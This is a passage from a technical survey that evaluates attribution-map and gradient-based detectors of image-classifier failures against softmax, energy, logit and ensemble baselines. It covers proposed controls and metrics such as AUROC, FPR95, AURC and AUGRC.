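ThirdEye's best result against SelfOracle was on the faulty networks, where it scored 84 to SelfOracle's 57. This suggests that the maps contained information about the faults that SelfOracle did not find in the images. But the images must also have contained strong signs of the coming failure, because the ensembles scored 93 on the same networks without access to their internal workings. The ensembles' members were healthy networks run on recorded images.

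More recent monitors also use other signals. *EvoEye* (2026) combines runtime signals from several modules of a driving system. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the strongest baseline in simulated highway driving, and 29.8 points more in simulated urban driving.

### Logits as a control

A map-based detector can beat the maximum softmax probability without using the spatial arrangement of the map, because it can recover the logit from the sum of an LRP map's values. A fair control is therefore a detector trained on the logits alone.

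Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) built such a detector, called Introspection-Net, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*. It has three layers and uses the classifier's logits to predict whether the classifier is right. They tested it on one network that classifies handwritten digits and another that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The table compares its AUROC with that of the maximum softmax probability.

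| Classifier and failures | Softmax probability | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, misclassified | 0.863 | 0.878 |
| Digits, random Gaussian noise | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| Digits, pictures of clothing | 0.937 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, misclassified | 0.676 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-10, handwritten digits | 0.926 | 0.997 |

The logits added little on misclassified images but a lot on unfamiliar ones. (0.241 is worse than guessing because the network was usually more confident about noise than about digits.) Correctly classified digits had higher logits on average than any group of failures. A map-based detector could produce similar gains just by measuring total relevance.

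To test whether the map adds useful information, researchers should train one detector on the logits and another on both the logits and the map, using the same images. If the second detector is no better than the first, the map has added nothing that the detector could use. Scaling every map so that its values have the same sum would also stop the detector from using that sum to infer the logit.

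None of the map studies described so far reports this comparison. Mohseni and colleagues compared maps with camera images, and Stocco and colleagues compared them with an autoencoder for camera images. Grewal and colleagues compared maps with uncertainty but did not test whether adding a map to the uncertainty score helped. Paxton and colleagues did not report a version of their skin-cancer detector without the maps.

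Advani and colleagues ran an equivalent test on internal features instead of attribution maps. They studied LaneSegNet, which draws the lanes around a car, and VAD, which plans the car's path. Their control for LaneSegNet used only the predicted lanes, and their control for VAD used the planned path, the car's current motion and the driving command. The table gives AUROCs.

| Failure | Internal features | Control | Both |
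|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet, inaccurate lanes | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD, path far from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD, contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internal features predicted failure well but gave no statistically clear improvement over the control. A high AUROC from a network's internal features is therefore not enough to show that they improve on a control, though this does not prove that maps would fail the same test.

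When Advani and colleagues counted either a large path error or a collision as a VAD failure, the internal features reached an AUROC of 0.844, below the 0.900 of a control that used the car's motion, the planned path and the driving command. A weaker control would have led to the opposite conclusion, because the driving command reached only 0.753 when combined with the car's motion and 0.815 when combined with the planned path.

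### What a detector may learn instead

A trained detector will use any difference between the two groups of examples, including a difference in predicted class. Comparing only images with the same predicted class tests for this, and the same check applies to entropy.

The same problem arises with driving manoeuvres. Advani and colleagues tried to predict when VAD's heading would differ from a human driver's by more than ten degrees. A detector given only the driving command reached an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Detectors with more information reached about 0.92, but every detector performed close to chance on sharply curved paths, so they had mostly learned to tell turns from straight driving.

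Brightness can mislead a detector because many maps depend on pixel values. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline always assigns zero attribution to a black pixel. If failures tend to happen at night, the detector may learn to recognise dark images. A control trained only on each image's average brightness and contrast would show how much of the result those two features explain. Researchers can also darken images that the classifier gets right, keep those it still gets right, and check whether the detector gives them higher failure scores than before.

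ThirdEye's weather-only laps partly test whether brightness explains its score, because they leave out the change in light. In the original study, it scored 80 with or without that change, but in the re-test it scored 19 points lower without the change than with it. The drop might be due to the unaltered light or to the milder conditions. Brightness cannot easily explain the results for the faulty networks, which drove in ordinary sunshine.

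But those results have another possible explanation. Stocco and colleagues set the threshold using a healthy network and say they counted false alarms on normal drives, although they also say they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms came only from healthy networks in sunshine, a monitor could score well by recognising a faulty network or bad weather, even if it could not tell when the car was about to leave the track. ThirdEye caught nearly as many failures three seconds ahead as one second ahead, which fits this explanation. Counting alarms during the safe parts of the same laps would test it.

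The type of noise is a particular problem for Introspection-Net. Because the digit classifier made few mistakes, Aigrain and Detyniecki created more by adding black patches to the test images and keeping those that the classifier then got wrong. The correctly classified examples were ordinary digits, so the detector could have learned the effect of a patch on the logits instead of the signs of an error. They also trained the detector on the same kinds of noise and unfamiliar images that they used to test it.

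A map-based detector trained this way would have the same problem, and a patch might be even easier to find in a map. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 patched images. A detector that only recognises patches has an AUROC of 1 if the test compares those 100 images with clean ones, but 0.5 if it compares them with the 900 patched images the classifier labelled correctly. Researchers should therefore include altered images that the classifier still labels correctly, and keep at least one kind of noise out of training to use in the test.

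## Detecting images from classes the network never learned

The ape-and-bear classifier mislabels any image of a meerkat because it has no meerkat class. Unlike a misclassified image of an ape, a meerkat image contains no evidence for a correct class, so a detector has to pick up unusual evidence for the chosen label.

The network may detect almost nothing familiar in the picture of the meerkat. All its logits are then low, and "bear" gets the highest one through small contributions from many places, so we would expect a faint, diffuse map. But the network may also detect spurious evidence, such as dark patches around the meerkat's eyes that resemble part of a bear's face. The map would then be compact and the logit high, as for a real bear. Entropy could flag the meerkat in the first case but would miss it in the second.

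### GAIA's two measures

*GAIA* (2023) describes a detector of the same name that looks for abnormal attribution inside a convolutional network rather than in a finished pixel map. Like Grad-CAM, it uses gradients that measure how much the output would change if one cell of a channel's grid changed slightly.

The version called GAIA-Z counts the cells whose gradient is not zero. For channel *k*, a grid of *W* by *H* cells, it computes

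$$d_k = \frac{\#\{(i,j) : \partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij} \neq 0\}}{W H}$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of the predicted class and $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of one cell. The failure score is the square root of the sum of the squared densities over all channels and layers. Suppose a known image has non-zero gradients in 2 of 16 cells in one channel and 4 of 16 in another. The densities are 0.125 and 0.25, and the score is 0.28. An unknown image with 12 and 8 non-zero cells has densities of 0.75 and 0.5, and scores 0.90.

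This is close to the compactness claim, since it treats evidence spread over many cells as a warning. *GAIA* justifies it with the principle that a feature that contributes nothing should get no attribution, and proves that a feature whose gradient is always zero gets none. The paper shows by observation that unknown images have fewer zeros, but the proof does not explain why.

A simpler possible explanation for the fewer zeros is that more neurons are active in the later layers. In a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs, a cell's gradient is normally zero only if every route from it to the output passes through a neuron that is switched off. Counting active neurons needs no backward pass and would be a good control, but none of the methods GAIA is compared with does this. The choice of target class should also make little difference, because it changes the sizes of the gradients much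 more than which of them are zero.

The other version, GAIA-A, uses average gradients. For each channel it computes

$$a_k = \frac{|\bar{g}_k|}{\sqrt{|\bar{g}_{\text{last}}|}}$$

and combines the channels as before. The numerator measures how strongly the channel affects the total activity in the last feature layer. The denominator measures how strongly that layer affects the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes. (The formula in *GAIA*'s supplement averages the absolute values of the gradients instead. Gradients of 2 and −2 give 0 under one formula and 2 under the other.)

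The denominator depends on the network's confidence. With *C* classes, the gradient for each class *c* is multiplied by $1 - C p_c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of that class. Probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 give multipliers of about −1.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while three equal probabilities give multipliers of zero. A low-confidence prediction therefore tends to have a small denominator and a high failure score. The numerator does not involve any class, so GAIA-A does not explain the predicted label as an attribution map does.

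### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The usual error measure is FPR95, the false positive rate when the threshold is set so that 95% of known images pass. A positive here is an image the detector accepts as known, so FPR95 is the share of unknown images that pass, and lower is better.

*GAIA* compares its scores with several others that work on a finished network. One is the energy score, which *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes as widely adopted:

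$$\text{energy score} = \log \sum_c e^{S_c(x)}$$

One score takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. It is 4.17 for logits of 4, 2 and 1, and 14.17 for logits of 14, 12 and 11, although the softmax gives both sets the same probabilities. A low score suggests an unknown image. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. ASH modifies the activations of a late layer.

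The table gives FPR95 and AUROC, averaged over five sets of unknown images for the CIFAR networks and four for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 50.6%, 0.895 | 82.8%, 0.743 | 77.0%, 0.793 |
| Energy | 39.8%, 0.922 | 83.3%, 0.742 | 71.0%, 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.2%, 0.950 | 77.3%, 0.763 | 54.3%, 0.846 |
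| ASH | 26.4%, 0.944 | 80.7%, 0.772 | 32.2%, 0.934 |
| GAIA-A | 12.7%, 0.975 | 69.0%, 0.864 | 37.4%, 0.919 |
| GAIA-Z | 3.3%, 0.993 | 29.1%, 0.949 | 52.9%, 0.869 |

GAIA-Z has a large lead on both CIFAR sets, where the network was a ResNet-34, but falls behind ASH and GAIA-A on ImageNet. ASH needs careful tuning, according to *GAIA*, whereas neither version of GAIA has settings to tune.

The averages also hide cases where GAIA-Z did worse than the maximum softmax probability. On a different CIFAR-100 network, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 0.972 for photographs of house numbers but 0.734 for TinyImageNet, a set of small object photographs that look more like the training data. The maximum softmax probability reached 0.778 on TinyImageNet. On the ImageNet network, GAIA-Z reached 0.979 for pictures of textures but 0.842 for plants and animals, again below the softmax score. GAIA-Z seems to do best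 when the unknown images look least like the known ones.

A further test on ImageNet took GAIA-A apart.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.0% | 0.793 |
| Gradients of the predicted class only | 71.0% | 0.781 |
| Denominator only | 67.0% | 0.845 |
| Numerator only | 56.7% | 0.846 |
| Both parts | 37.4% | 0.919 |

Adding the numerator to the confidence-based denominator raised the AUROC from 0.845 to 0.919, so the gradients added information that this measure of confidence lacked. This is among the better evidence that a network's gradients add information beyond its confidence. But the version that explains only the predicted class, which is the closest to an ordinary attribution map, was no better overall than the softmax score, so the useful information apparently did not come from the reasons for the predicted label.

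Both versions of GAIA also worked better with gradients from deeper in the network. With gradients from the first of the ImageNet network's four blocks of layers, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 0.496, about the same as guessing, and GAIA-A had 0.613. With the last block, they reached 0.869 and 0.919. The first block is closest to the pixels, so a gradient map at full resolution might lose most of the signal. LRP passes relevance down by different rules and might keep more of the signal.

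GAIA adds little computing time when a computer processes many images together. On one graphics card, in batches of 128, a CIFAR image took 0.24 milliseconds with the softmax score, 0.52 with GAIA-Z and 1.01 with GAIA-A. Processed one at a time, CIFAR images took about 5 milliseconds each with the softmax score and 36 with either version of GAIA. For ImageNet, in batches of eight, the times were 49 milliseconds with the softmax score, 54 with GAIA-A and 87 with GAIA-Z.

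### Masking what the map marks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps*, use a finished map, and so come closer to the original hypothesis. Their method, MECAM, darkens the regions that the map marks and measures how far the network's features move:

$$x' = x \otimes (1 - M), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (v_i - v'_i)^2$$

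Here *M* is the map, and *v* and *v′* are lists of *d* features for the original and darkened images. A large shift suggests a known image, because the features depended on the region the map highlighted. The network has classification outputs at several depths, and the method combines a map from each.

The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on photographs of skin lesions or microscope images of tissue, with chest X-rays as the unknown images. The Grad-CAM row uses the same masking procedure with a Grad-CAM map.

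| Method | Skin, ResNet-18 | Skin, ResNet-50 | Tissue, ResNet-18 | Tissue, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.746 | 0.547 | 0.931 | 0.975 |
| Energy | 0.899 | 0.601 | 0.957 | 0.986 |
| Masking with Grad-CAM | 0.912 | 0.659 | 0.662 | 0.747 |
| MECAM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.997 |

The kind of map evidently matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues credit the combination of depths, but in a separate test the deepest output alone reached 0.995, against 0.997 for all four. MECAM's maps also differ in applying a softmax across the classes at each position, so they mark where the predicted class scores higher than the others. This could matter more than combining depths.

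The task is easy, though. Skin photographs and stained tissue are in colour and X-rays are grey, so checking the colours would separate them without a neural network. A harder test would use skin conditions missing from the training set.

MECAM also differs from the attribution-based confidence of Jha and colleagues in how masking is expected to affect an unfamiliar image. Jha and colleagues expect masking to change the image's label, while MECAM is based on the expectation that its features change little. Both can be true of the same image, since a small shift in the features is enough to change the label when the top two logits are close. A detector that measured both the feature shift and the label change would show whether they carry separate information.

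Adversarial images, which are altered to force a wrong label, usually have a correct label among the network's classes, but the evidence for the wrong one may be as odd as anything in an unknown image. Attribution-based detectors check whether the label changes when parts of the image are masked, as with the patches that Jha and colleagues tested. For these detectors a compact attribution map is a warning sign, whereas GAIA treats spread-out gradients as one, so a single threshold on compactness cannot work for both. An attacker may also imitate normal evidence. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which altered inputs mimicked familiar features in the hidden layers. They argue that gradients with respect to the network's weights should be harder to imitate because there are far more of them.

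### A heatmap learned from examples

*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2022) uses a second network, a decoder, that learns to produce a heatmap. Unlike an attribution map, this heatmap does not explain the classifier's prediction. Training the decoder requires known images and a set of outliers, which are images from outside the classifier's training data.

For each outlier, the researchers take the label that the classifier assigns and find the training image with that label whose features are most similar to the outlier's. They scale the pixel values of both images and subtract the outlier from the training image. The difference is the heatmap that the decoder should produce. For a known image, the target heatmap is zero everywhere. The decoder receives only the classifier's last features and its predicted label. To compute the failure score, the researchers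 take the largest absolute value among the three colours at each pixel of the finished heatmap, then average these values.

| Known images (ResNet) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | ReAct | Learned heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.842 | 0.867 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.722 | 0.760 | 0.855 | 0.853 |

These AUROCs are good, but the decoder had an advantage over energy and ReAct, which limits unusually high activations. The decoder trained on 10,000 outliers for the CIFAR networks and 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet, whereas the other two methods learn from none. The test images came from different collections than the outliers, but performance on one type of network still fell considerably when Hornauer and Belagiannis used fewer than 10,000 outliers.

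The decoder gets all its information about an image from the features. Comparing it with a yes/no classifier trained on the same features, labels and outliers would show whether producing a heatmap helps. Without that comparison, the results are evidence for learning from outliers but provide little evidence about attribution.

Hornauer and Belagiannis also brightened photographs of known classes or reduced their contrast, and counted flagging them as correct. If the classifier still labels a brightened photograph of a horse "horse", the flag is a false alarm for anyone trying to catch wrong answers.

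### Where attribution stands against newer detectors

Seleznova and colleagues re-tested GAIA on publicly available networks. For each set of known classes, they used one network trained from scratch and one pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs and then adapted. They were promoting a rival method, so their choice of tests may favour it. However, their comparison covers conditions the original GAIA paper does not. The table gives average AUROCs. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the class averages, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

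| Method | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch | ImageNet, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.617 |
| Energy | 0.843 | 0.855 | 0.839 | 0.676 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.839 | 0.922 | 0.613 | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.837 | 0.907 | 0.436 | 0.747 |
| GAIA-A | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.879 | 0.474 |
| GAIA-Z | 0.886 | 0.640 | 0.727 | 0.687 |

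On the networks trained from scratch, at least one version of GAIA beats the energy score and both feature-based scores. On the pretrained networks, the feature-based scores do best, and GAIA-A does worse than random guessing on ImageNet. GradPCA, the rival method, learns the usual directions of each class's weight gradients and flags images that depart from them. It scored 0.940 on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, and 0.902 and 0.821 on the two ImageNet networks.

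Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities GAIA depends on. The larger collection may also have included some of the classes that the test treats as unknown. Either way, the methods that did well on pretrained networks compare each image with known images, which GAIA does not do. Testing the typicality claim requires the same kind of comparison, but with maps instead of features, so GAIA's poor results on pretrained networks are mainly evidence against compactness.

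Vision transformers are another weak point, and *GAIA* acknowledges performing worse on them. *LibraGrad* (2024) traces the broader problem with gradient-based attribution to parts of the transformer that unbalance the gradients on the backward pass, and reports that correcting them improved every gradient-based method it tried. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), plain gradients and integrated gradients located objects well on convolutional networks but worse on several transformers. Across eight networks, none of the gradient or Grad-CAM-style methods placed more than 60% of its attribution inside the object's outline, compared with 18% for a random map.

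### From unknown classes to ordinary mistakes

The experiments on GAIA, MECAM and the learned heatmap all compare images from known classes with images from unknown ones. They do not show whether the scores also detect mistakes on known classes, such as an ape that the network labels "bear". GAIA-Z may miss such mistakes because its score should hardly change with the predicted label. If the ape activates the network much as other apes and bears do, the gradients will look normal even though the answer is wrong.

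The standard test even penalises a detector for catching such mistakes, because it counts every known image as one that should pass. Suppose a network labels 80% of known images correctly. A perfect failure detector gives a score of 1 to every wrong answer, including those on unknown images, and 0 to every right answer. The correctly labelled 80% of known images then score below every unknown image, and the other 20% tie with the unknown images, so the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90. For 95% of known images to pass, three quarters of the tied ones must pass. If ties are broken at random, three quarters of the unknown images pass too, so the perfect detector has an FPR95 of 75%. A detector that ignores misclassified known images but spots every unknown image would get an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of zero.

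Studies that measured both kinds of failure suggest that success at detecting one carries over only partly to the other. Wu and colleagues' explanation size and the logit-based Introspection-Net both improved on the softmax score much more clearly for unknown images than for misclassified ones. The softmax score also did best overall when Jaeger and colleagues graded scores on whether they caught wrong answers.

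The better detector in practice therefore depends on the mix of failures, because the AUROC for separating failures from correct answers is an average over the types of failure, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose a map-based score has an AUROC of 0.99 for unknown images and 0.60 for misclassified ones, while the softmax score has 0.85 and 0.88. If 40 of every 100 failures are unknown images, the overall AUROC is 0.76 for the map-based score and 0.87 for the softmax score. The map-based score would do better only if unknown images made up more than about two thirds of the failures.

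## Testing the signal against confidence scores and random baselines

An AUROC above 0.5 shows that a map-based score is better than guessing, but the map may still be unnecessary. The network's own confidence may rank the images better, or something simpler than the map, such as the predicted class or the clutter in the picture, may account for the score's performance. A fair test has to compare the score with the network's confidence and with these simpler features.

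### The maximum softmax probability

Most tests of failure detection follow the design that Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in 2016. They ran a trained classifier on its test images, separated the right predictions from the wrong ones, and measured how well the maximum softmax probability distinguished the two groups.

| Images | Error rate | Average probability when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
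| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

The probabilities assigned to wrong answers were far too high, but AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. A map-based score with an AUROC of 0.80 on CIFAR-10 would be well above random guessing but much worse than the confidence score the network already computes.

The maximum softmax probability was still the best score overall when Jaeger and colleagues made their comparison six years later, and more recent work on familiar images supports this. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, changed each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it two degrees or compressing it as a JPEG. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted label stayed the same with how little the top probability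 moved. Over 16 combinations of convolutional network and image collection, its average AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for the maximum softmax probability, and it was lower in all 16. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. This result is a reason for caution about the attribution-based confidence of Jha and colleagues, which also counts how often a label stays the same, although that method concentrates its changes on the pixels the map marks.

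The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.950 on STL-10, a collection of object photographs, but 0.778 on retinal scans. Attribution maps therefore have more room to help on tasks like the retinal one.

### Stronger rivals

The energy score, which uses the overall level of the logits, beat the softmax score in many of the tests on unknown classes but did worse at catching ordinary mistakes. In the same 16 combinations, Kalita and Singh measured an average AUROC of 0.784 for energy and 0.804 for the largest logit. The gap between the top two logits scored 0.874 and the entropy of the probabilities 0.870, both close to the softmax score. They attribute energy's weakness partly to how they trained the final layers, which left the scale of the logits uncalibrated. Even so, the results show that a map score should be compared with a baseline suited to the kind of failure being tested.

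Computing a map takes extra time, so a fair comparison allows the baseline extra time too. One such baseline averages the network's predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939, though on another set of 13 networks it only matched the softmax score. Kalita and Singh also tried an ensemble of five final layers on top of the same features, which scored 0.854 against 0.851 for a single layer. Fully separate networks can differ much more from one another, and ensembles of them beat the map-based ThirdEye in simulated driving.

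Another group of competing methods uses named visual concepts. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) presents ORCA, which uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text. ORCA describes each class by a list of *K* concepts, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. CLIP scores the image against every concept of every class, and ORCA keeps the *K* highest-scoring concepts. It predicts the class with the most concepts among these *K* and uses that class's share of them as the confidence. If *K* is 10 and eight of the top ten concepts belong to "camel", the confidence is 0.8. A second version gives higher-ranked concepts more weight.

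The table shows results for one version of CLIP. Each cell lists the AUROC, then the FPR95, which here means the share of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names, softmax score | 0.889, 58.7% | 0.812, 71.1% | 0.794, 72.9% |
| Average over concepts, softmax score | 0.893, 58.8% | 0.825, 67.4% | 0.808, 71.3% |
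| ORCA, counting | 0.873, 50.5% | 0.834, 67.4% | 0.808, 69.2% |
| ORCA, weighted by rank | 0.890, 52.7% | 0.834, 67.0% | 0.809, 71.7% |

ORCA improves AUROC by at most 0.01 over the average of the same concepts, and not at all on CIFAR-10. It does let fewer wrong predictions through on CIFAR-10 at the 95% setting. However, the four methods choose slightly different labels, so they are not all ranking the same mistakes. A map-based score avoids this problem because it doesn't change the labels. ORCA may compete with maps mainly as an explanation, since "humps on back" is easier to act on than a bright patch.

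*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to identify which visual attributes matter for the task, then uses CLIP to build a second version of the classifier that relies on those attributes. It flags a failure when the two versions disagree. On test images that differ from the training data, the method's reported Matthews correlation, a measure of how well the flags match the actual failures, is higher than the baselines'. Where running a second network is practical, attribution maps need to be tested against simple disagreement between networks.

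### Random baselines and what they rule out

A map-based score can detect recognition failures well for reasons unrelated to how the network used the image. Researchers can test for this by replacing the score, the map or the network's weights, while keeping the original record of which predictions the trained network got right and wrong.

| Replacement | What remains | What equal performance would mean |
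|---|---|---|
| A random number for each image | Nothing | The score contains no detectable signal |
| A random map | The scoring procedure | The map's pattern does not matter |
| A map from a network with random weights | The image and the network's architecture | The signal does not depend on what the network learned |
| The map of another image with the same predicted class | The predicted class | The class explains the signal |
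| The raw image in place of the map | The image | No map is needed |

A random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but any one test will depart from that by chance. For $n_f$ failures and $n_s$ successes, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_f + n_s + 1}{12\, n_f\, n_s}}$$

With 100 failures and 900 successes, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of 0.03, so about 95% of random scores have an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56. With 10 failures and 990 successes, the range widens to between 0.32 and 0.68. Trying many statistics makes lucky results more likely. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated, useless statistics on the set with 100 failures, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.56 on average. Researchers should therefore choose the statistic using different images from those in the final test.

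The random map matters most as a baseline for scores computed by altering pixels. Blacking out random pixels also tests how easily the predicted label changes, so it may detect some failures without any attribution. Suppose attribution-based confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 with the real map and 0.78 with a random one. The real map then adds only 0.02 to the 0.28 above chance that comes from altering random pixels.

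A random map can be made by drawing new random values, which removes everything about the original map, or by shuffling the original values among the pixels, which removes only their locations. Shuffling doesn't change an entropy score, so a shuffled map can't test one, but it is a good test of scores that depend on location, such as distance from the class average or compressed file size.

For the random-weights control, researchers keep the architecture, replace the learned weights with random numbers, and map the same image for the label that the trained network chose. Several sets of random weights are better than one. Edges and bright areas can still shape these maps. A cluttered photograph may produce a diffuse map under any weights and also be hard to classify, so the map's entropy would predict failure without showing anything about the network's reasoning. Random weights can also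 make the target logit negative, which may reverse the signs of an alpha-beta LRP map, so scores that depend on sign need careful interpretation.

Swapping maps between images with the same predicted class tests for the class confound described earlier. The swap should ignore whether each prediction was right, because otherwise wrong predictions would receive maps from other wrong predictions and the signal would remain. A stricter version also requires the images to have similar softmax probabilities. Any performance lost in that swap comes from information that neither the predicted class nor the probability contains.

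The raw-image control computes the same statistic on the photograph instead of the attribution map. The entropy version uses brightness in place of relevance, and the file-size version uses the size of the compressed photograph. The control takes almost no computing time and could reveal that a score only measures how busy the photograph is.

Suppose the entropy of the maps has an AUROC of 0.74, which falls to 0.68 when maps are swapped within each class, 0.62 with random weights and 0.60 on the raw images. Most of the apparent success would then come from the class, and some of the rest may come from the picture. The controls overlap because some classes have busier pictures than others, so their contributions cannot be added up. The real maps still did better than every control, so no single control would account for all of the entropy score's performance.

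### Measures of success

In this example, a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. A detector flags the 200 images with the highest failure scores and catches 70 of the mistakes. The table compares this with flagging 200 images at random.

| | Detector | Random flagging, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 70 | 20 |
| Correct predictions flagged | 130 | 180 |
| Precision, share of flags that are mistakes | 35% | 10% |
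| Recall, share of mistakes caught | 70% | 20% |
| Mistakes among the 800 images kept | 30, or 3.75% | 80, or 10% |

Precision and recall both change as the threshold moves. A precision-recall curve plots them against each other, and the area under it, the AUPR, summarises performance across all thresholds. A random score has an AUPR about equal to the failure rate, which is 0.10 in this example, whereas its AUROC would be 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured AUPRs of 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on CIFAR-100, although the AUROC was higher on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has the lower AUPR because failures are rarer there, so a random score would get only 0.05, compared with 0.21 on CIFAR-100. AUPR shows how many false alarms to expect when failures are rare, but comparing it between networks with different error rates can mislead.

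The last row of the table gives the selective risk, which is the error rate among the images kept, here 3.75%. This figure matters most to someone who relies on the unflagged answers. The coverage is the share of images kept, here 80%. Selective risk also depends on the network. If only 20 of the 1,000 predictions were wrong, the selective risk at 80% coverage could not exceed 2.5%, even with a useless detector. Detectors should therefore be compared on the same network at the same coverage.

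To summarise every coverage in one number, many researchers use the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Ranking the images from most to least trusted gives

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{mistakes among the first } k \text{ images}}{k}$$

A lower AURC is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point out that this formula gives too much weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. With 1,000 images, a mistake in first place adds 0.0075 to the AURC and a mistake in 500th place adds 0.0007, so a few chance mistakes near the top can determine which detector scores best.

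On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gave a better score to one method than to another that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking of mistakes, because the second method had a few very confident failures. Many of the images behind such failures were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also amplify the effect of labelling errors. This is a particular problem for map-based scores, because they are meant to catch confident mistakes.

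The software used to compute AURC can also affect the result. Jaeger and colleagues found that one earlier program broke ties between images at random, which added noise, and that another let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve, which favoured some methods. These details can change a comparison because many confidence scores are tied at 0 or 1.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted mistakes by all images instead of only the accepted ones. In the example this gives 30/1,000, or 3%. Averaging it over all coverages gives the AUGRC, where G stands for "generalized". For ordinary right-or-wrong errors it follows from the AUROC and the accuracy *a*:

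$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

If the detector only sorts images into flagged and unflagged, its AUROC is 0.78 and its AUGRC is 0.025. Random flagging gives an AUGRC of 0.05, and a perfect detector gives 0.005. A mistake ranked first counts about twice as much as one ranked 500th under AUGRC, compared with ten times as much under AURC. In a benchmark of 13 scores based on the set-up of Jaeger and colleagues, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six image collections.

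A map-based score on a fixed network does not change the network's labels, so accuracy is constant and the AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as the AUROC. Reporting the AUROC and the selective risk at the intended coverage would be enough for most purposes.

### Whether the map adds to confidence

A map-based score can perform worse than the softmax score and still be useful if it catches different mistakes. The direct test is similar to the logit control described earlier, but it compares a detector fitted on confidence alone with one fitted on confidence and the map score. Both detectors rank the same new images. The confidence detector should also receive the predicted class or, in a stricter version of the test, all the logits.

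Kalita and Singh give a mathematical condition for when an extra signal is redundant. For their consistency measures, they prove that nothing can be gained if the network's response to small changes is unrelated to correctness among images with the same logits. The same reasoning applies to maps. Writing *z* for the logits and *M* for the map, the map adds nothing if

$$P(\text{right} \mid z, M) = P(\text{right} \mid z)$$

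To check roughly whether an attribution map adds information beyond confidence, researchers can group images with nearly the same confidence and test whether the map still separates right predictions from wrong ones within each group. When Kalita and Singh grouped images by the gap between the top two logits, the size of the network's response predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the chance level of 0.5. Adding label survival to a model that already had the softmax score and the logit gap raised the AUROC by 0.001, while adding both consistency measures lowered it by 0.001.

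The consistency score was no longer redundant with softmax confidence when something had corrupted the confidence itself. It separated clean images from images that an attacker had slightly altered to force mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.83. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.37, because the network was usually more confident about the altered images. Consistency also helped with noisy photographs, but a detector fitted on noise did not keep this gain on other kinds of change. The promising results for attribution-based confidence on adversarial patches fit this pattern.

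Two studies come close to testing the typicality claim, but they measure distances between feature vectors rather than attribution maps. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured how far each CIFAR-10 image's features were from the average for its predicted class.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.923 |
| Softmax probability and entropy | 0.924 |
| Distance from class average | 0.822 |
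| All three together | 0.881 |

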